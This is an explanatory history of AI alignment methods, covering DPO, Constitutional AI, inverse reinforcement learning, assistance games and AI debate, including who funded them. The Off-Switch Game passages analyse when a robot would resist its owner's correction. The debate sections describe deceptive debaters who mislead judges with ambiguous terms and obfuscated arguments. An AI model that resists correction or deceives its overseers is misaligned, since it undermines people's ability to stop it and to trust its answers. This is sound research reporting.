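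The method had started with music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took a network that had learned melodies from 30,000 songs and rewarded it for following rules of composition, with a penalty for straying from the melodies it already knew. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost zero, and listeners preferred the new tunes. *Sequence Tutor* argues that a handwritten reward is rarely complete, so the system should keep what it learned from data. This reasoning later mattered for language models.

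*Sequence Tutor* uses mathematics from a branch of control theory. Todorov (2006), at the University of California, San Diego, defined a class of control problems in *Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems*. In these problems, a system moves between states with certain probabilities when nobody controls it. A controller can change those probabilities, but is penalized for the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the original ones. This form of penalty let Todorov calculate the best control directly. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, restated these problems as the minimization of a KL divergence. *Sequence Tutor* then treated a trained network as the uncontrolled system.

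This line of work had several kinds of funder. Todorov acknowledges a grant from the National Science Foundation. The music paper's acknowledgements list Google Brain, Canada's science agency NSERC and the MIT Media Lab Consortium, whose members are mostly companies. The chatbot paper's acknowledgements also list the consortium, along with MIT programmes that supplied computing. OpenAI then applied the penalty to larger models and to rewards based directly on human judgments.

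### Direct Preference Optimization

RLHF with PPO is cumbersome. Stiennon and colleagues needed four networks: the model in training, a frozen copy of the original, the reward model and a network that estimated future reward. The model in training also had to generate new text throughout. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), from Stanford University, showed that a single stage of training directly on the comparisons could pursue the same goal.

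Their derivation starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. This problem has a known exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best possible model, π\*, multiplies the original model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because there are far too many possible answers. Ziegler and colleagues had published the same solution without Z(x) in 2019, but used it only to estimate how far their training fell short of the best result.

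The Stanford group turned the formula round to express the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

As in 2017, only the difference between two rewards matters in the Bradley-Terry formula. Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so the term that nobody can compute disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can supply. If y₁ is the answer people preferred and y₂ the one they rejected, the loss for that comparison is

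−log σ(β log(π(y₁|x)/ρ(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/ρ(y₂|x)))

where π is the model in training and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so the predicted chance that people prefer y₁ is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes y₁ four times as likely as before and y₂ half as likely. With β at 0.1, the difference is 0.1 × (1.39 + 0.69), or 0.21. The prediction rises to 55% and the loss falls to 0.59. A prediction of 73% would require the first ratio to be about 22,000 times the second. Small changes can produce a ratio that large because the probability of a long answer is a product of hundreds of smaller probabilities.

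Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model because the quantity β log(π/ρ) serves as one. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this loses no generality under mild assumptions. Any Bradley-Terry reward function can be written in this form, ignoring terms that depend only on the prompt, which affect neither people's choices nor which model is best. The loss gives the most weight to comparisons that the model currently gets wrong. When the group removed this weighting, the model could degenerate into nonsense.

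In tests on Reddit summaries, GPT-4 judged DPO's output better than human-written summaries 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Human volunteers preferred DPO to PPO in 58% of direct comparisons. The evidence was weaker for dialogue. The only available PPO model had been trained by other developers, and the researchers could not get it to beat an untrained model, so they compared DPO with a different method. None of the models had more than about six billion parameters. DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO can train on new prompts that nobody has judged.

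The Stanford work depended on data that companies had released. The summary comparisons came from OpenAI's 2020 paper, and the 170,000 dialogues came from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021. Stanford contributed the algebra and made the method practical for groups without a large engineering team.

The acknowledgements list a seed grant from two Stanford institutes, a grant from the US Office of Naval Research, a graduate fellowship for one author and computing from a Stanford research centre. Two authors were also fellows of the Canadian research organization CIFAR. The seed grant came from a programme called *Generative AI for the Future of Learning*, which suggests an interest in education. The Navy grant's number dates it to the 2020 fiscal year, about three years before the paper. Neither grant appears to have been intended to fund an alignment technique, so by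 the standard used for earlier cases, these funders deserve credit mainly for supporting the researchers.

Developers adopted DPO quickly. Meta used it for its Llama 3 models in 2024, reporting that it needed less computing than PPO at large scale and produced models that followed instructions better. The Chinese company Alibaba used it for Qwen2.5 the same year. By early 2025, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) taught it to students as an alternative to RLHF, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reviewed its many variants.

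### Constitutional AI

DPO simplified the training but still needed people to make the comparisons. Anthropic had already tried to replace many of those people with a language model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why. Their previous assistant often gave evasive answers because the contractors who judged it had rewarded evasion as harmless.

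The method has two stages and starts with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful. In the critique-and-revise stage, the researchers give this model a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model usually complies. They then ask it to criticize its answer according to a written principle and rewrite the answer to address the criticism. They repeat this four times, each time drawing a principle at random from a list of 16. They then train a fresh language model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

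In the next stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another language model receives both answers and a principle, such as a request to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say, and answers a multiple-choice question about which is better. The researchers record the probability it assigns to each option and fit a reward model to these probabilities. The rest of the training is the same as in RLHF. The researchers called this method reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

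The method removed the human labels that identified harmful answers, but people still did much of the work. The reward model learned from 182,831 comparisons about harm made by a model and 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness made by people. Contractors had also written 42,496 of the harmful prompts.

Contractors then talked to the finished models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters, and compared their answers. At any given level of helpfulness, they found the constitutional models less harmful than models trained with human judgements on harm, and the constitutional models were almost never evasive. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because the contractors were now told to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were harmless, whereas the other models had learned from judgements made under the old instructions. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this change, which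 makes the size of the improvement hard to interpret.

Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores of the revised answers, though the researchers expected it to make the answers more varied. For large models, asking directly for a rewrite worked almost as well as asking for a criticism first, and the criticisms were often inaccurate. With too much training, the model became preachy and, regardless of the question, told users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

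### Where the constitution came from

Anthropic's acknowledgements list no outside funder. Of the methods in this family, this one looks most like a company invention, though several of its parts have earlier versions elsewhere.

DeepMind had already used written rules. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, broke good behaviour down into detailed rules for a chatbot called Sparrow and asked people to judge whether it had followed them. People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. The main difference in Anthropic's method is that a model does the judging. Bai and colleagues note the resemblance and admit that DeepMind chose its rules more carefully than they chose theirs. Maja Trebacz, a co-author of the Sparrow paper, commented on a draft of the Anthropic paper.

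The Anthropic authors call three earlier methods "very similar" to the critique-and-revise stage. One came from OpenAI, and another came from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. In *Ethical-Advice Taker*, Zhao, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) gave question-answering models a written ethical principle and checked whether they stopped relying on stereotypes. The models did not respond appropriately to the principle. A few examples helped, but the improvement did not carry over to new subjects. Ai2 and a Microsoft doctoral fellowship paid for the work.

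Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, had a model rewrite its answers using written comments and then trained it on the best rewrites. In a simple test of removing offensive words from a sentence as instructed, the largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the smallest 1%. This helps explain why the 2021 experiment failed and Anthropic's succeeded. Academics had the idea of correcting a model with written principles before models were good enough to use them, and companies were paying for the larger models. Ethan Perez co-wrote both the feedback paper and *Constitutional AI*.

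University and non-profit researchers had also tried to teach machines moral judgement directly. The best-known attempt was Delphi, which researchers at Ai2 and the University of Washington described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Delphi read a description of a situation and replied with a verdict such as "it's rude". It had learned from a large collection of people's judgements about everyday situations, not from stated principles. Members of the public found it surprisingly good but also biased. Delphi shows that others were working on the problem in public a year before Bai and colleagues, but they do not cite it, and there is no evidence that Anthropic's method came from it.

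On this evidence, Anthropic itself took the step of using AI judgements in place of human ones to train a large assistant to avoid harm. The researchers behind it had long worked with the older method. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown had helped write both the 2017 paper and OpenAI's 2019 paper before moving to Anthropic. The researchers also thank Christiano for discussions.

### Open recipes and published principles

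Both lines of work have since spread beyond the companies that started them. In 2024 Nathan Lambert, co-author of the history of RLHF discussed earlier, and others at Ai2 published *Tülu 3*, a complete recipe, with data and code, for turning a raw language model into an assistant. The recipe first trains the model to imitate good answers, then applies DPO, and finally trains it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. A model from OpenAI made many of the comparisons for the DPO stage, so the recipe combines Stanford's algorithm with the kind of AI feedback that Anthropic had used. Ai2 kept the same order of stages for its Olmo 3 models in November 2025.

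Chinese companies also published their training methods, though usually without the data. DeepSeek, which the hedge fund High-Flyer finances, simplified PPO in 2024 by removing the network that estimates future reward. Its version generates several answers to the same question and compares each score with the group's average. For its V3 model, released that December, DeepSeek also used the model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions, and credited the approach to Constitutional AI. For the reasoning model R1 in 2025, it used automatic checks for mathematics and code but kept reward models for helpfulness and harm.

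The written principles began as a research convenience but have since become public documents. Bai and colleagues picked their 16 principles ad hoc and thought a larger group should eventually redo them. In 2023, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models as a list of separate principles. In January 2026, it replaced the list with a long document that explains the reasons behind the principles, arguing that a model needs to understand why it should behave in a certain way.

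OpenAI has moved in a similar direction with its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. In December 2024 its researchers described a way to train models to recall written safety rules and reason about them before answering. In "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI" (October 2026), OpenAI reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to what people want comes first, within limits that OpenAI sets. The company dropped much of the detailed advice on style, reasoning that more capable models will meet situations no instruction covers and will have to use judgement. It is also looking for training methods that would teach models why the principles matter. Outside researchers can read the values and try them on an open-weight model, but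 the values don't come with a training recipe like the one Ai2 released, so they aren't enough to reproduce OpenAI's own training.

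## Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from their own behaviour, whereas RLHF relies on their judgements of what a system has done. It starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it, which is the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. Universities did most of this work. AI companies have used little of it to train their chatbots, even though the 2017 preference paper called its own method an instance of assistance games, one branch of the field.

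### From control rules to taxi routes

Control engineers met this problem first. Normally an engineer chooses a quantity to minimize, such as fuel burned, and calculates the control rule that minimizes it. At the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research institute, Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from a rule known to be optimal and worked back to the criteria it optimized. They solved some simple cases in their ten-page memo. In better-known work from 1964, Rudolf Kalman asked when a linear control rule is the best possible one for some quadratic objective. NASA soon paid for a study that applied the idea to people operating controls by hand, assuming that they too were trying to optimize something.

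Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought the problem into AI with *Learning agents for uncertain environments* (1998). The paper cites a 1978 study of firms' demand for labour by the economist Thomas Sargent, and a paper by another economist, John Rust, on whether people behave as the theory of optimal decisions predicts. Russell evidently knew that economists had worked on related questions, though the citations don't show how much he took from them.

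Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three methods for inferring a reward from a person's behaviour. Two apply when the person's whole policy is known, and the third when there are only some recorded examples. All three ran into a problem the paper calls degeneracy, in which many different rewards fit the same behaviour.

Suppose someone always chooses coffee over tea. A reward of 1 for coffee and 0 for tea explains this, but so does 1 for coffee and −100 for tea. Zero for both also fits, because a person who doesn't care loses nothing by always picking coffee. Now suppose the coffee machine breaks, and repairing it would reduce the person's reward by 5. The repair is worth it if tea has a reward of −100, but not if it has a reward of 0. A helper that has only watched the person choose drinks cannot tell which reward is right.

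Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward that separates the observed behaviour most sharply from the alternatives. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, that gives 1 for coffee and −1 for tea. This rules out the all-zero answer, but nothing the person did shows that the preference is that strong.

The ambiguity matters less for a machine that only has to imitate. Abbeel and Ng at Stanford proved in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that their algorithm would perform nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, even if it never recovered that standard. The best-known application was helicopter flight. Researchers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight and used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter to do advanced manoeuvres, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018). A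 machine that has to help in new situations needs more evidence. One way to get it is to watch the person do several different tasks, which Jiang and Singh of the University of Michigan studied in 2017 with a co-author at Google.

Real people are also inconsistent, and a method that assumes perfect choices copes badly with that. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that people usually choose well but sometimes don't. Their rule for the probability of a path is

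P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z

where R is the total reward along the path and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all the available paths. With only two options, this is the same formula that the 2017 team used for pairs of clips. Someone who picks coffee on 73% of mornings therefore values it about one point more than tea, so the lapses reveal how strong the preference is. Someone who never picks tea still leaves the size of the gap open. The name comes from the principle behind the formula, which is to match the average features of the observed behaviour and assume no further preferences.

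The Carnegie Mellon team tested its inverse reinforcement learning method on 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, whose cabs recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks. The team described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and learned how much the drivers disliked each one. On 7,403 trips set aside for testing, the predicted route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 79% of the distance. Predicting the fastest route gave 72%, and two rival methods scored between these two figures.

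### A machine that is unsure of its goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two problems with using these methods to build a helpful robot. A robot that learns its owner's reward and adopts it as its own will want coffee for itself, when it should want its owner to have coffee. Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that people act efficiently, as if nobody were watching, but quietly making a cup of coffee is a poor way to teach a robot how to make one.

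Their answer was the assistance game, in which a person and a robot act in the same world and both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a range of possible values for θ and narrows that range by watching the person, so both gain when the person teaches the robot. Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, two of the Oregon researchers behind the 2012 work on preference queries, had described a similar model with colleagues in 2014. In that model, the person was treated as part of the environment and had no reason to teach.

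In the paper's example, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and makes two items while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person working alone would make two staples. But the robot would take that as a clear preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 at the start, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of 4.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this case to prove that an expert's ordinary behaviour is not always the best demonstration.

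*The Off-Switch Game*, a follow-up paper by the same four authors, argues that this uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to accept correction. Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner stops it whenever the action is bad, the average is 6. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch working, even though nobody has programmed it to obey.

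The main objection is that this depends on the robot having an accurate model of people. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should ignore an owner who is wrong more than 40% of the time. This threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident, so a robot that is 99% sure the action is good should ignore anyone who is wrong more than 1% of the time. A robot that has misread its owner's behaviour could become that confident about the wrong goal, and would then resist correction when its owner most needed to stop it.

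Defenders reply that the robot should consider a wide range of goals and use a realistic model of how people behave. Some results support this. In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot learned best when it expected the person to be fairly efficient but not perfectly so. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) showed how to solve assistance games without assuming that the person is rational. But this reply only partly answers the objection, because somebody still has to supply the realistic model, and the robot cannot learn a goal that its designers left out.

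### Money for a centre

The 2016 paper acknowledges DARPA, a National Science Foundation fellowship, Berkeley's Deep Drive Center, the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell was setting up at Berkeley. One of the DARPA awards came from a programme called Simplifying Complexity in Scientific Discovery, whose title does not suggest a connection to alignment.

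On 29 August 2016, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced a founding grant of $5,555,550 over five years from the Open Philanthropy Project. Open Philanthropy's account of the grant listed inverse reinforcement learning first among the topics the centre might study. By the standard used for earlier cases, Open Philanthropy therefore deserves credit for backing the technique as well as the people. It did not pay for the core idea of assistance games, which had appeared in June.

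Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to establish AI safety as an academic field. It considered Russell more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, but most of that was already committed. The centre could have used up to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later on, while the grant averaged $1.1 million a year. Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the result and knew of no other funder likely to offer a large sum soon.

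It later added $200,000 for students and postdoctoral researchers. In January 2021 it renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years, according to the grant record *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied much of its money.

### The Minecraft experiment

For years, researchers tested assistance games only on toy problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a small Minecraft world, and an assistant has to help without seeing the plan. Each block correctly placed or removed adds a point to the score, and each mistake subtracts one.

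PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, did badly at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after careful tuning, it completed only 7% of the house. The Berkeley team suspected that PPO had trouble learning what the person wanted and how to help at the same time, so they separated the two. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which plans by simulating possible moves. It also predicts the finished house and the person's next action, so it can plan without knowing either. With the same simulated person, it built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158.

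The team also tried eight models of the person, a small test of the objection about modelling people wrongly. Two models assumed that people build the house more or less optimally. These built much faster than real people, predicted real actions poorly and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from models that combined planning with imitation of five real players, recorded over 18 sessions. The results support the objection, but a modest amount of data greatly reduced the problem here. The training and test houses came from the same collection, though, which made the task easier.

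Sixteen people then each built a house alone and with each of three assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for a model trained to imitate human assistants. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a participant removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the rest. Responding to this mild form of correction is little evidence of whether a more capable system would let people switch it off.

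Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with full RLHF, because people would have found it hard to judge single moves such as a step to the left. The experiment shows that assistance games can work at this size, but not whether they work better than full RLHF, the method that companies use. The money came from the National Science Foundation, a US defence fellowship, Open Philanthropy's support for CHAI, and an Open Philanthropy fellowship for Laidlaw.

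### Why companies went another way

The traditional explanation for the neglect of these methods is that they require too much computation. Arora and Doshi list this among the central difficulties of inverse reinforcement learning, because the computation grows disproportionately with the size of the problem. Planning around an unknown goal adds to the difficulty. But Malik and colleagues reduced the computation needed to find exact solutions to assistance games by an exponential factor, and the Minecraft world was small enough for a university laboratory to train on. Frontier companies have far more computing power, so this explanation fits the early neglect better than the later neglect.

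A lack of commercial demand is a less convincing explanation, because an assistant that asks what its user means and saves them work sounds like something a company could sell. It seems more likely that companies had little reason to switch once RLHF worked. Lambert and colleagues noticed that papers on RLHF seldom mention inverse reinforcement learning, and they attributed this to the engineering path by which a stable method emerged. CHAI had less engineering help. Open Philanthropy gave a partner organization $250,000 to hire engineers to work with CHAI, after hearing from professors and students that the centre could make more progress with that help.

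The poor fit with language probably mattered most. A taxi driver has a destination and a few possible turns at each junction, but someone writing a web page has no recorded goal and an enormous choice of words. RLHF avoids this difficulty by having people choose between two answers, and a one-line formula models that choice well enough. An assistance game needs a model that can predict what someone will do next throughout a conversation.

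Language models may now be able to fill that role. Laidlaw and colleagues propose that one model play a user with a task in mind while another judges whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would have to discover the task by talking to the simulated user, so training would reward it for asking questions. It would gain nothing by fooling the user, because the judge would know the task. In 2025 this was still a sketch, and an assistant trained this way would inherit any mistakes in how the language model imitates people.

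## Debate between AI systems

RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning both depend on people who can recognize or demonstrate good behaviour. Neither helps much when nobody can check a system's answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that in such cases a second AI system should attack the first one's answer while a person judges the argument. All three authors worked at OpenAI. Researchers have since tested debate on language models and proved several theorems about it, but unlike RLHF, it has not become a standard part of training chatbots.

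### The game

Two copies of the same system receive a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and then a judge decides which copy made the most useful true statement. Because one copy's win is the other's loss, the system can train by playing against itself, as AlphaZero does. After training, people can use the opening answer without holding a debate.

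The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater that lies will usually lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, and training will push both towards telling the truth. Irving and colleagues thought only experiments could show whether the claim holds for a given kind of question.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge would choose Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one side gives up because it has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would be conceding that Alaska was not the best answer, so Bob would win.

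Neither debater mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. A full comparison of the two places would branch into many arguments, but the debate follows only one. If both sides play well, that argument contains the point that decides the question, and the judge can reach the right answer without hearing the rest.

### What a limited judge can settle

To estimate how far this could go, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast computer program. In complexity theory, "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, such a program can answer the questions in a class called P. If a single adviser hands it a proof to check, it can settle the larger class NP. With two opposing advisers, it can settle any question of the form

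∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here q is the question, H is the judge's program, and a result of 1 means yes. Alice makes the statements x₀, x₂ and so on, and Bob makes the ones in between. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The formula means that Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge says yes. If longer questions can have longer debates, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

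Counting prime numbers shows how debate can save the judge so much work. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. The two figures must add up to 170, so at least one is false. Bob, her opponent, picks a false one, Alice splits that half again, and after about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. A range of a trillion numbers takes 40 rounds, so the judge does 40 additions and tests one number instead of a trillion.

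This result assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Bob has to be able to count the primes to know which of Alice's figures is false. He may also be unable to talk human judges out of a falsehood they already believe. Irving and colleagues listed this among their worries, and admitted that training a powerful system to be convincing sounds dangerous. They presented the link to complexity theory as an analogy.

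AI debate draws on mathematics that was already decades old. In 1981 Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer published a theory of alternation, in which a machine switches between checking whether some choice works and whether every choice works. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) locates the basic idea of debate theory in that work. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, introduced interactive proofs, in which a checker puts random questions to a single untrusted prover. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that these proofs can settle every problem in PSPACE.

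Shamir's method needs only one prover, but it requires the full details of the checking procedure, which it turns into algebra. Nobody can do that with a person's judgement, so debate theory treats the judge as a black box that answers questions, and relies on a second debater to find the flaws. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied competing provers in 1997. In 2013 Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum applied the idea to checking work that a customer delegates to other people's computers.

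The 2018 paper cites none of this research. For the PSPACE result it cites Michael Sipser's textbook, which suggests that alternation had become general knowledge. By the standard used for earlier cases, credit for the core idea therefore goes to OpenAI. Irving and colleagues say they found it while trying to understand amplification, a method in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones for an AI system to answer. They name no funder, so OpenAI's donors presumably paid for the work.

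### Guessing a digit from six pixels

The same paper contains the first demonstration, which uses pictures because language models in 2018 could not argue usefully. Two players see a handwritten digit that is hidden from the judge, a small neural network. The honest player names the right digit and the liar names another. They take turns revealing one pixel at a time, and after six pixels the judge decides which digit fits them better.

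The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six randomly chosen pixels. With debate, the honest player won on 88.9% of the digits. With four pixels, the corresponding figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

Much of the gain depended on making the liar commit to one wrong digit in advance. When any mistake by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest player won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games. Random pixels are also an easy baseline to beat, because an honest player will pick informative ones. The team did not train the players, but used a search program that chose each pixel after trying 10,000 continuations against the judge. The experiment therefore shows that honesty wins when both sides play well, but not that training would produce such players. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) credits a later project by Vojtěch Kovařík with using debate to train an image classifier.

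The players could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. Irving and colleagues considered this essential, because debating whether a coin came up heads is not useful if the judge never sees the coin.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

OpenAI began testing debate with people in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, lists Irving and Long Ouyang among the main researchers. Ouyang was later lead author on the InstructGPT paper. Most of the questions were physics puzzles with counterintuitive answers.

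Dishonest debaters soon found tricks, such as using an ambiguous term and settling on its meaning only after hearing the reply. The team countered this with cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later argument and so cannot choose a meaning to suit it.

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described a problem they could not fix, which they called obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the mistake is. If the honest debater challenges a step at random, the judge will find nothing wrong with it 99 times out of 100. The judge can't reject all long arguments, because a correct one may look the same.

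The theory did not account for obfuscation because it assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power and could always find the bad step. The experiments were small and used deliberately tricky questions, so they show that obfuscation is possible but not how common it would be. Still, they undermined the central claim by showing that a lie can be easy to tell and hard to refute even when the opponent knows it is a lie.

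### Debates about science fiction

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues at New York University tried questions with firmer evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), they asked people hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Software marked the quotations as genuine, so they served the same purpose as the pixels. Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on the university's debate team.

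The researchers compared debate with what they called consultancy, in which a single expert argues for a randomly chosen answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, even though an average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. Dishonest consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. Obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem, perhaps because a short quotation could settle many disputes.

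Debate gave no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. The model kept repeating quotations and engaged poorly with its opponent's points. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who did better with a dishonest GPT-4 consultant than with an honest one.

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a better result from AI debaters on questions from the same collection. The researchers used the newer GPT-4-Turbo, generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

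| Study | Experts | Judges | Right with debate | Right with consultancy | Right without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | 50% (chance) |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | 50% (chance) |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

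The better model and the selection of arguments probably explain why the two studies disagree about AI debaters. The New York team itself suspected that its instructions to GPT-4 were not good enough. Two earlier experiments with people in 2022 also found no benefit from debate, but those debates lasted only one or two turns and the judges could skim the text for 90 seconds.

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, since few real assistants are wrong half the time. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) added a tougher one, the judge answering alone. They tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and mostly weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat the judge working alone when the debaters had a text that the judge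 lacked, though giving the judge the text worked at least as well. On the other tasks, debate helped a little or not at all. Unlike Khan and colleagues, they found that choosing the best of several arguments made little difference.

Irving and colleagues had suggested using debaters who know more than the judge as a stand-in for debaters who think better, and the story experiments did this. When Kenton and colleagues tested debaters who were more capable than the judge, most of debate's advantage disappeared. This is a serious problem for the method, because the stand-in seems to have made debate look better than it was.

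Kenton and colleagues got a more encouraging result for training when they let the AI choose which answer to defend. Judges believed a single consultant as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates, they were much better at rejecting a debater's wrong choices and only slightly worse at accepting its right ones. Training on debates should therefore reinforce fewer of a model's existing mistakes than training with a consultant would. However, the researchers did not train any debaters. They also suspected that the judges performed worse because they had learned to answer questions rather than weigh arguments.

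Results with newer models are still mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) covers ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to judge. Debate helped the human judges. In one of the tests with AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were both 85% accurate without debate, so their starting accuracy can't explain why debate affected them differently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 90% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

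Researchers have also returned to the old worry about human beliefs. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a test in which a language model writes speeches whose evidence and conclusions are fixed in advance, while the style of reasoning varies. This separates the effect of presentation from that of the facts. By contrast, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues for using debate to supply a training reward.

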